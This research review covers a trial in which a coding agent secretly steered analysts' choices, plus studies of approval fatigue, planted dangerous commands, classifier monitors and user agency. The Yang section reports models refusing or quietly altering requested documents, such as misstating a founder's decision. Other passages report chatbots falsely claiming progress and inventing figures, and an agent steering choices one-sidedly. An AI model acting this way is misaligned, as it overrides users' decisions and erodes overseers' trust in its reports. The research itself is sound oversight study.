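Herdagdelen and colleagues used this method with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what caused what. According to 新智元, all of them could program fluently in Python or R and had passed a test of causal inference. Nine in ten rated themselves proficient or expert. However, nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis, according to Cornelißen's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

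Each analyst spent about an hour using Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8, on data about the fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had enrolled in the voluntary advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to subsidise the service for every farm or discontinue it. It had set a threshold of about a 3% to 4% increase in productivity from the service, but had not defined productivity.

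The analysts had to make four choices before answering. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to each rate of following, assuming the coin produced groups of equal size.

| Choice | The two options | Followed the lean | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more | 90% | 80 points |
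| Comparison | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or compare their levels with statistical adjustments | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% | 62 points |

With 50 analysts, the differences between the four rows could easily be due to chance. The choices mattered a lot, since each could move the estimate by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. For example, advice to use more fertiliser might raise the yield per hectare but lower the yield per dollar spent, so a programme could pass on one measure and fail on the other even if neither analysis contained an error.

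A separate coin flip set the agent's lean on each of the four choices, and a fifth set its lean on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the lean as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that choice, and make the strongest case the data supported. They also told it not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and allowed it to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. Nobody guessed that the experimenters had set the agent's views.

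These rules prohibited deception but let the agent be one-sided. Cornelißen reports that the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. A human colleague with a strong opinion might do the same, but the analyst would probably know that the colleague had a favourite method and allow for it.

### The four registered effects

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered four effects to estimate. The first and last were large and statistically significant, but the other two, which concerned the final recommendation, were not significant.

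| What the lean might affect | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts chose, across the four analytical choices | +72 points | 95% interval from 60 to 83; p < 0.001 |
| Whether analysts recommended the policy the agent favoured | +17 points | p = 0.069, not significant |
| Whether analysts recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate | +23 points | p = 0.110, not significant |
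| Whether analysts who had already taken a side switched | +53 points | p < 0.001 |

On the final recommendation, 54% of analysts favoured expanding the programme when the agent leaned that way, compared with 36% when it leaned against. With only 25 analysts in each group, the trial was too small to measure this 18-point difference well. The simple margin of error would be about 27 points either way, so the true direct effect could be zero or quite large.

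The agent's lean on the recommendation may have mattered less because, once an analyst had an estimate, the board's threshold largely determined what to recommend. But the agent had influenced the choices that produced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

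The exact 82% is uncertain, because the analysis covered at most 50 recommendations and Herdagdelen and colleagues had not preregistered it. The mechanism is still plausible, and it matters for testing because a tester who randomised only the lean on the final recommendation would have found a modest effect and might have concluded that the analysts were fairly independent.

The estimate for switching sides comes from 38 cases in which an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed (about 12 of 20 cases) and 6% of the time when it agreed (about 1 of 18). The 6% shows how often people changed their minds anyway. The effect is clear, but its size is uncertain because there were so few cases.

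Analysts who had stated a preference deferred less than the group as a whole, with an effect of 53 points compared with 72. But the analysts chose whether to state a preference first, and those who did may have had firmer opinions to begin with, so the difference does not prove that committing to a view first reduces deference.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, according to Cornelißen. Researchers register plans in advance so that they cannot choose an analysis after seeing which one gives the best result, and a plan written partway through a trial offers less protection. The late registration hardly affects the main finding, because a coin flip decided the leans and even the lower end of the confidence interval is 60 points. It matters more for the switching result, which rests on few cases and requires someone to judge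 from a conversation whether an analyst had already taken a side.

### Were the analysts persuaded, or did they go along?

The 72-point effect reflects both analysts who were persuaded by a good argument and any who accepted a suggestion simply because it was offered or because the choice did not seem worth the effort.

Some of the evidence suggests that analysts deferred to the agent. On 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. On 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. 新智元 describes an analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading background material and writing a detailed plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

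Other evidence is consistent with analysts having been persuaded. After the task, they remembered most of their decisions accurately, which would be surprising if they had paid no attention. Analysts who had followed every lean were about as confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100 on average) as those who had resisted at least once (73). Analysts who had merely gone along might have been less confident, but they might also have thought too little about the choices to doubt them.

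When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. This could mean that the arguments had persuaded them, or that they had gone along with the agent and then repeated its argument when asked for a reason, since it might be the only one they had heard.

Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, which is less damning than it sounds because the questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other. Someone who learned a statistical argument from a textbook would normally answer such a question with the argument and not mention the textbook. The omission still matters to readers of the analysis, who can't tell from the written justification whether the analyst thought of it. The 52% who rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's may have sincerely meant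 that they agreed with it.

Professionals do sometimes deny an influence when asked about it more directly. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted the listed price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

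The analysts in the Anthropic trial could not see that a coin flip had determined which arguments the agent would give them. But the agent made those arguments openly and the analysts could have challenged them, so it goes too far to call the result classic subliminal manipulation, as Alex Imas of Google DeepMind did, according to 新智元.

Even analysts who were sincerely persuaded, and who reasoned well about the arguments in front of them, could still have let the agent choose those arguments. Analysts with the same data and similar training reached opposite conclusions depending on the coin, so they cannot have been responding only to the balance of arguments for the two options. They were responding to the half of the case that the agent presented.

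An experimenter could test how much persuasion matters by having some agents state their preference without giving reasons. If analysts followed a bare preference almost as often as one with reasons, persuasion would explain little of the effect. The experimenter could also give the analysts a similar problem a week later without the agent. Analysts whom the agent had persuaded should choose the same method again and be able to defend it against the alternative.

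### Does expertise protect people?

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, says that experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. With only 50 analysts, all of whom had passed the same test, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from any of these. It also had no novices for comparison.

Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, had twenty professionals with varying expertise in data science use the same agent to complete a hiring assessment from a major US company while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they finished less of the assessment as a result.

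The two findings are compatible. Expertise helps people notice that a solution is invalid, and Iqbal's assessment contained errors. In the cooperative's analysis, both options were valid, so an expert who checked the agent's choice would have found nothing wrong with it. To reject that choice, the expert would have needed a reason to prefer the alternative, and people don't learn from training in statistics whether a farming cooperative should care more about land or money.

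### The analysts who worked without AI

Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had involved AI found serious errors of method or coding in six of the 11 done without it (55%) and three of the 50 done with it (6%).

This is weak evidence for 新智元's claim that experts can no longer manage without AI, because the 11 analysts chose to work without it and were not assigned to that group by the experimenters. They may have differed from the others in skill, motivation or how they normally work, and any of these could affect both speed and errors. The group is also so small that a 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 23% to 83%.

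The agent probably did help, because the gap in errors is large and coding agents are good at catching the kind of mistake that invalidates an estimate. To measure how much it helped, an experimenter would have to randomly assign analysts to work with or without AI. The lack of random assignment to AI does not weaken the 72-point estimate, which compares analysts who all used the agent.

If the benefit is real, deferring may have been sensible for the cooperative, because a valid analysis based on the agent's preferences is more useful to the board than an invalid one based on the analyst's own. The board could get a valid analysis that reflects the analyst's preferences if the agent wrote the code and the analyst made the choices, but the trial does not show that people divide the work that way when left to themselves.

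### What one session can say about repeated use

The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Someone who has studied farm productivity for ten years would probably have a firmer view of how to measure it. One session also cannot show whether users become more sceptical as they learn an agent's habits or check it less as they come to trust it.

When both options are defensible, users would find it harder to learn to discount the agent's advice than they would with ordinary advice. People usually discover that an adviser is unreliable when its advice turns out badly, but in this case no later result will show that the agent's choice was a mistake. A user could follow the agent's usual preference for years without a reason to question it.

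When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it any preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In the trial, five fair coin flips set each agent's preferences, so any two analysts had a one in 32 chance of working with agents that shared all five. Outside the trial, most colleagues using this agent for the same analysis would encounter the same preferences, and would encounter them again the next time.

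We don't know how often users would follow those preferences. An agent that hasn't been told to argue for one side might present both options fairly, and users might then follow its preference less than 86% of the time. But it might also write its preferred method straight into the code without mentioning the alternative. Users could then match its preference almost every time, as the teacher did with the aquarium tickets, because they wouldn't know there was a choice.

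## How reliance changes over weeks and months of use

Users of the coding agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Over months of such use, people might learn where an agent tends to go wrong and get better at checking its work, or they might get used to it and stop checking. Researchers cannot tell which happens from an hour-long experiment, so they also use logs, repeated observation of the same people and longer trials.

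### What each kind of study can establish

The easiest way to study how reliance changes over time is to compare new users with people who have used an agent for months, using the agent's usage logs. The logs cover many people doing real work, but the two groups may differ in ways other than experience.

Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent. The 800 cautious ones let it run without asking permission in 15% of their sessions, and the 200 keen ones do so in 45%, for an average of 21%. Most of the cautious people then stop using the agent, and after 750 sessions only 40 of them remain, along with 160 of the keen ones. The average is now 39%, although nobody has changed their habits.

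Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each person with their own earlier behaviour, but they need many sessions per person. The Anthropic dataset behind the 20-hour figure contains about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, so it is more useful for describing users in general than for tracking individuals. Even with enough sessions, a person's behaviour may change for other reasons. Over the same months, the agent probably improved, its maker may have changed the settings, and the person may have moved to different work.

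A randomised trial controls for these other causes because they affect every group alike. Sarraf and Iden's planned four-week experiment comparing versions of an assistant could show whether its design affects how reliance develops. Experimenters also need a group that works without an assistant to find out whether using one changes people at all.

### More automatic approval and more interruption

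Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by the number of sessions they have had. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have changed how they do it. Newcomers check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

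Users may plausibly interrupt more because they have become more watchful, but some of the increase would happen even if they had not. A user who approves each action can object by refusing permission. Once approval is automatic, the only way to object before the agent finishes is to interrupt it. A fairer comparison would count refusals and interruptions together.

People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that in 32% of interruptions, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. The article also reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

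It can be reasonable for users to intervene rarely if the agent makes few mistakes. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These users seem to have intervened less as the agent became more capable, which is consistent with appropriate reliance. But the figures don't measure whether users still caught the mistakes that remained.

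The difficulty of the work also complicates comparisons between new and experienced users. When customers' agents acted through Anthropic's API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks involved a human in some way, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds of them. If experienced users take on harder tasks, they will approve fewer steps individually even if their attitude to the agent has not changed.

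*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check on Anthropic's figures. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who agreed to publish their logs, and about 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote practically all the code kept by developers rose from under 20% to over 50%. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and this rate stayed stable over time.

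That does not contradict the rise Anthropic found, because Baumann and colleagues tracked the whole group by date and did not compare users by experience. A steady influx of newcomers could hide a change among those who stayed. The findings do conflict on how often the agent asks for clarification, and an agent that seldom asks leaves more of the oversight to the user. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt it, while Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns.

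Interruptions are also only a small part of how users respond. In the *SWE-chat* data, people corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished responding to about 46% of prompts. The rate was about the same when the agent wrote nearly everything. These users were not passive, but they were reacting to results they could see, and a correction comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

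*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that those who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily take the same care when they approve its actions. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also reported more approval without close review. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

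People may therefore be focusing on the decisions that seem worth their time, which would be sensible given hundreds of requests. A plan also gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does. But the choice of farm productivity measure in the trial of 50 analysts could appear in either a plan or the code, and a user who examines only plans would miss it in the code.

### Do individual users change?

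*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) comes closer to showing change within individuals. It compares the early and later reviews of each person who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to software projects. Over time, 52% became more likely to approve the code, 28% became less likely and 20% did not change. Random fluctuation alone should have produced about as many decreases as increases, so the general rise in approval was not just due to strict reviewers leaving.

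The title suggests that reviewers had become habituated, meaning they responded less to something after seeing it often. Better code could produce the same pattern. Later reviews also took longer, which would be surprising if reviewers were approving code with little scrutiny. But the measured time may include days a submission spent in a queue, so it is a poor guide to reading time.

People also appear to differ in how they oversee agents. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted code submissions by agents and compared core developers, who do much of a project's work, with peripheral ones. Core developers more often suggested alternative solutions during review, while peripheral developers tended to accept submissions before all the checks were complete. If the proportions of the two groups in a log shifted over time, the log would appear to show a change in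 behaviour even if no individual had changed.

The difference in Anthropic's logs probably arises both because some people become more willing to approve an agent's work and because the people who remain after hundreds of sessions are unlikely to be typical of those who started. Anthropic could estimate how much each matters by checking how often people who reached 750 sessions had approved automatically in their first 50. If they had already done so in 40% of those sessions, experience would explain very little of the difference.

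### Whether people still catch a dangerous action

Approval rates measure the quality of oversight only if researchers know which actions people should have refused. Anthropic introduced such an action in a coding study with 1,053 hired testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

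Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered at least 50 requests. This is more direct evidence of declining vigilance than a rising approval rate is, because the command clearly deserved refusal.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment at random for each tester. If it did, the difference could be attributed to the number of earlier requests. People who click quickly get through more requests, so they may be overrepresented in the late group. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful throughout.

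Anthropic published the experiment to justify a new default called auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. If that rate holds in ordinary use, people who stop reviewing individual actions could be safer than those who continue, as long as the classifier is running.

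Automatic approval became the default for most individual and team subscribers on August 14, 2026. Before then, users who approved everything automatically had chosen to do so, but newer users may do so only because they never changed the setting. Comparing the logs of users who joined in 2025 with those of users who joined in late 2026 would therefore show a jump in automatic approval that has nothing to do with trust or habit.

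Permission settings can also make a momentary decision permanent. By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about running commands. If someone clicks "don't ask again" when tired, that choice will still apply months later, perhaps without the person remembering it. In the logs, this would look like steady reliance, although the person decided only once.

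### What software practitioners say about their own monitoring

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people why they approve the permission requests they do. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about the requests at first, but they kept being similar, and "after that, I stopped caring".

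Others had become more cautious, including one interviewee who did so after reading horror stories about agents. In the survey, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Some people evidently feel attentive without reading everything, perhaps because they look only for certain warning signs.

The same person may monitor an agent closely in one situation and hardly at all in another:

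| What affected monitoring | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Risk | 76.6% check requests more carefully when they involve writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges |
| Importance of the task | 70.1% oversee the agent more closely when the work is important or risky |
| Trust | 31.8% pay less attention once the agent has performed reliably |
| Time and fatigue | 42.1% sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information |

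One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something and shipped the code without reading any of it. If deadlines become more common at a company over a year, its staff will appear to trust their agents more, even if their opinion of them hasn't changed. A study of reliance over time therefore has to record the stakes and the time pressure at each measurement.

Participants reported on their own behavior only once, so the third who said they had become less careful were relying on their memory of how careful they used to be. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. They recruited through professional contacts and online communities, where people with strong views on agents may be more likely to respond.

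Developers have proposed agent permission systems that predict what a user would allow from the user's past decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A system that treated those approvals as the user's wishes would keep granting permissions based on a few weeks of careless decisions.

### When the record of past use outweighs the present request

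An assistant that remembers its user can also resist when the user changes their mind. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant builds an understanding of a person from earlier exchanges and lets it override what the person now asks for, without their permission. In one of the public complaints Yang collected, a user asked a general-purpose AI assistant to write one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant pointed out that the user had already announced several final attempts that day, called this procrastination and refused.

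To test this under controlled conditions, Yang had six AI models each hold a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. The executive was sure the decision had been right in some conversations, wavered in others, and came to regret it in the rest. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason. An executive who had defended the removal, firmly or with doubts, asked for a letter offering Alex the job back, while one who had regretted it asked for an announcement that the company would look for someone else.

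Each model went through each version 15 times, for a total of 270 runs. In a second scenario, a founder discussed taking a company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board about the decision. Each model also went through this scenario 15 times.

| Model | Supplied the letter or announcement about Alex (of 45) | Added or changed something unasked | Wrote the board email as requested (of 15) |
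|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 of 26 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 of 34 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 of 44 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 of 44 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 |

Most of the unrequested changes to the documents about Alex were apologies or conciliatory phrases that left the decision intact. The problems with the board email were more serious. In 36 of 90 runs, the model wrote that the company was pausing or delaying its plans to go public, when the founder had decided to drop them. In another 45, it withheld the email.

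Yang also gave five of the models the requests about Alex with no preceding conversation, and they complied all 130 times. So the models did not generally refuse requests to rehire Alex or to close the door. But the history conflicted with the final request in all three versions of the conversation, so Yang's comparison cannot separate the effect of that conflict from the effect of a long conversation about a sensitive subject. A version in which the executive's final request was consistent with the earlier discussion would separate the two.

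Some of the resistance was also reasonable. A human adviser who had spent an hour helping someone defend a decision would want to know why that person had suddenly reversed it. Of the 41 times Claude withheld a document, it asked for an explanation or reconsideration 38 times and refused outright three times. Asking is much easier to defend than quietly changing the decision, because the user can answer. Still, the executive had asked for a letter, not advice, and a model could have written the letter and added its concerns underneath.

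Whether an earlier conversation should override a user's current request depends on whether the user asked for that. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant followed the earlier instruction and declined, which delighted the programmer.

Yang's experiment with people, in which many sent an altered investment letter, also tested assistants that objected openly. When the assistant questioned the decision before drafting anything, between 47% and 60% of people went on to send their cancellation letter, compared with 88% when it complied. Citing the person's own earlier reasons had no detectable effect beyond that of questioning the decision. The interruption itself seems to have caused most of the drop, with the assistant's memory of the person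 adding little.

None of these histories lasted more than a single session, so the experiments do not show what happens after months of stored memories. If an assistant does steer people back towards what they used to want, their behaviour will look unusually consistent in long-term logs, and a researcher could mistake that consistency for a stable preference.

### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

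Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reliance will deepen over time because agents erode the abilities people need to supervise them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in 1983, called an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are on the rare occasions when they have to take over.

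Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents in several steps, and the evidence for agents gets weaker along the way.

| Step in the argument | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more steps, faster, than users can follow | Direct, mainly from interviews and reports by developers |
| Repeated requests for approval dull people's attention | Direct, from the survey by Salerno and colleagues and Anthropic's planted commands, though not over months |
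| People who hand over the work lose skill at it | Mostly inferred, from older automation and from other uses of AI such as essay writing |
| People who have lost skill become worse at overseeing agents | Inferred from older automation |
| Developers train agents on careless approvals, so agents become better at winning approval | A hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential feedback loop |

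The evidence cited on lost skill includes early findings that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. This may only mean that the task took less effort, and writing an essay with help is quite different from supervising an agent. The evidence cited on oversight comes from interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but busy people whose skills haven't declined take them too.

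Their slogan, "Oversight degrades the overseer", covers both fatigue and loss of skill, which need different remedies. A night's sleep may restore a tired reviewer, but it may not restore the skills of a programmer who has written no code for a year. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment occurred within sessions, so it is at most evidence of fatigue or habit. To test for a lasting loss of skill, Anthropic would have to bring the testers back rested and compare them with people who had not spent the intervening weeks approving requests.

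Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference makes adapting to agents harder, but people may still adapt. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which is some evidence, though ambiguous, that people learn when to intervene.

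A stronger objection is that results can improve even as oversight gets worse. Suppose an agent makes 10 serious mistakes in 1,000 actions and its user catches half of them, so five get through. A better agent makes only one in 1,000 actions, but its user has stopped paying attention and catches only a tenth of them, so 0.9 get through on average. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that more capable agents get more dangerous jobs, so each missed mistake does more harm. Whether their argument is a reason for alarm depends on whether the harm per missed mistake grows faster than the number of missed mistakes falls, and approval rates don't show this.

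The feedback loop in the last step would be the most serious consequence if it occurred. An agent trained to win approval from tired people might learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. Developers could test for this by measuring how well approvals in their training data predict correct work. If approvals became less predictive later in sessions, those late approvals would be poor training data.

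### Drift in what seems worth checking

People can also keep their skills but stop feeling they need to use them. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) describe drift as a gradual shift away from how a person would otherwise have thought or acted. Cognitive drift changes what someone believes, how confident they need to be before acting, or which interpretations they still consider. Behavioural drift changes what they do, such as which tasks they delegate and how often they verify the output.

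One proposed explanation for drift is that the person and the AI system adapt to each other. In this account, people ask questions that reflect what they already think, and rely on the system for part of the evaluation of its answers. The system tailors its replies to their apparent preferences and tends to agree with them. Over many conversations, people consider fewer alternatives and become more confident without having learned anything new. Fluent, personal replies make this hard to notice, because people ordinarily take fluency as a sign of competence.

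This research framework contains no new data, but it identifies a risk that tests of skill would miss. An analyst who has worked for a year with an agent that always suggests yield per hectare might still be able to calculate yield per dollar and explain when to use it, but may no longer think to ask which measure suits the farms they are studying.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues add that drift is not always harmful. Someone who asks an assistant about statistics every day may stop verifying simple answers because they have learned enough to recognise a bad one. To judge whether drift is harmful, researchers need to know whether confidence has risen faster than accuracy or, for judgement calls, whether the person still considers alternatives. By the paper's definition, identifying drift also requires estimating how the person would have changed without the AI system, which cannot be done using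 only logs from people who use it.

### Controls for a study lasting months

A study of long-term reliance should first measure people before they use the agent, then randomly assign them to use it freely, use it in a restricted way or work without it. Everyone should do comparable tasks at each measurement. Otherwise, people who move on to harder work will appear to have changed their attitude to the agent. The experimenters need to keep the model and its permission settings the same throughout, or introduce each update to randomly chosen people at different times, so that they can distinguish the effect of the update from the effect of experience.

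At each measurement, experimenters should plant both wrong and correct actions, because a falling rejection rate can mean better or worse oversight. Suppose two users each review 20 of each kind, and in the first week both reject 12 wrong actions and 4 correct ones. Three months later, the first user rejects 6 wrong actions and 2 correct ones, while the second rejects 12 wrong actions and no correct ones. Both reject fewer actions than before, but the gap between their rejection rates for wrong and correct actions has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 20 for the first user and grown to 60 for the second.

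Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors too, which they call canaries, but warn that employers could use such monitoring to judge staff. People who fear that would check more carefully than usual, so a study should keep individual results from their managers. Planted errors should also be rare, because users who see one every few minutes will learn to look for them and become more vigilant than they would otherwise be.

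For choices with more than one defensible answer, experimenters can randomise, at each measurement, which option the agent favours. If the agent's effect on users' choices falls from 72 points to 40 over three months, users have become more independent of its suggestions. The favoured option has to vary between occasions as well as between people, because an agent that always favoured the same option could gradually change a user's own preference. The user would then keep choosing that option even if they had stopped listening to the agent.

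Ratings need a control because the way people use a scale can shift over time. Someone who rates an agent's proposal at 7 out of 10 in January and 5 in April may have become more critical of the agent, or more critical in general. Asking them to rate the same proposal both times, along with one written by a person, helps to separate these explanations. The group without the agent should do the same, since answering the questions again can change the answers.

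Experimenters can distinguish fatigue from lasting change by testing people at the start and end of each session. If people's results at the start stay the same from month to month but are always worse by the end, they are getting tired and recovering. If the results at the start also get worse over the months, and do so more than in the group without the agent, that is evidence of a lasting change.

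The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, whether or not they kept using the agent. Those who quit may be the ones who trusted it least or the ones it served worst, and leaving them out would bring back the problem with the logs. Where colleagues work closely together, experimenters should assign whole teams to the same group. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest that one person's lower standards for checking can spread to people around them who do not use AI. If so, standards would also fall in a control group that works alongside AI users, and the experimenters would underestimate the effect.

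## Checking users' reports that AI makes them more capable

Many people who use AI every day feel more capable because of it, and point to better pay, new skills or problems they have solved. Someone can check an AI system's work carelessly and still achieve more with it than without it, so evidence of poor oversight does not show that these people are wrong.

Beacock and colleagues, who work at Google and the firm Gemic, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. The users first recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, and often looked through their recent chatbot conversations with them. In 12 cases, a friend or relative joined for another hour, which helped reveal differences between what users said about themselves and what people close to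 them had seen.

Users most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. Beacock and colleagues sorted these gains into five dimensions.

| Dimension | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete tasks | Liam photographed a broken door, and ChatGPT recognised a part that Liam could not name |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar discussed philosophy with a chatbot to organise ideas |
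| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Angela used a chatbot to calm down and see a situation clearly |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Teddy used AI to work out people's personalities from their LinkedIn profiles before meeting them |
| Structural | Deal with institutions | Koh learned enough about autism to assess the clinicians supporting Koh's son |

Several people described large changes in their lives. Charmaine, in Singapore, used AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings, and credited it with her higher pay and with male colleagues taking her more seriously. Lotte, a flight attendant in Germany, became a DJ after AI helped her make music. Rhonda, an American business owner, said AI helped her recognise spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult.

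If these accounts are accurate, the people in them achieved more of what they wanted, which is a gain in agency even if they could not have done it alone. Liam, for example, needed a working door and did not have to learn about door parts to gain agency. *AI Shifting the Dynamics of Agency* (Korkman and St. Gray, 2026) reports a similar view from discussions among user researchers. On this view, nobody can know how to do everything, so people who use a tool for a task do not necessarily give up their agency.

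### Why people kept using chatbots that had failed them

Rhonda once asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly said the work was nearly finished, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She made it herself but kept using the chatbot, because one failure mattered less to her than everything else she felt it had done for her. Sal, a medical student, received investment advice from a chatbot that included an invented figure. He said the mistake could not break his trust because he had never trusted the chatbot.

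This fits poorly with the usual account of why people use machines. In models from the 1980s, people need a machine to be reliable before they will use it, and their trust grows in steps as it performs well and falls when it fails. Beacock and colleagues instead saw users start out enthusiastic and keep using the chatbot despite serious errors. They propose that chatbot users mainly evaluate themselves, and tolerate mistakes if they feel more capable with the chatbot.

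The finding is easier to explain if people consider the consequences of an error, as well as the AI's accuracy, when deciding whether to use it. Teddy, a salesman, said that using AI was worth the risk when errors were rare and would do little harm. A chatbot also does many jobs, so a person can stop trusting it with presentations and still ask it about recipes.

The choice of participants may also explain part of the result. Beacock and colleagues recruited daily chatbot users, so anyone who had given up on chatbots after a ruined presentation was unlikely to be in the study. The study shows that some people keep using AI after serious errors, but not how common such people are.

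### Who reported the largest gains

People whose lives were unpredictable tended to report the largest gains. Angela worked several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with a strong network of friends, used AI mainly for administration and lesson planning, and described much narrower gains. Isaac, who already felt in control of his life, reported none.

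AI may well help people most when they lack other help. Someone with a doctor in the family gains less from a chatbot's medical explanations than someone with nobody to ask. But people may also turn to AI when things are going badly, and many lives improve after a low point anyway. Angela might have left her partner that year without a chatbot. Only a comparison with similar people who did not use one could show how often people make such changes on their own.

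Confidence also mattered. Lila had long doubted her abilities and assumed that whatever a chatbot wrote was better than anything she could write. She kept asking it to revise her work emails, then berated herself for wasting time. When Teddy's chatbot got stuck, he switched to another one.

Most of these enthusiasts were also worried. Travis valued AI's help with data analysis, but caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb". Few people felt more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself. An actor in Berlin described a "feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

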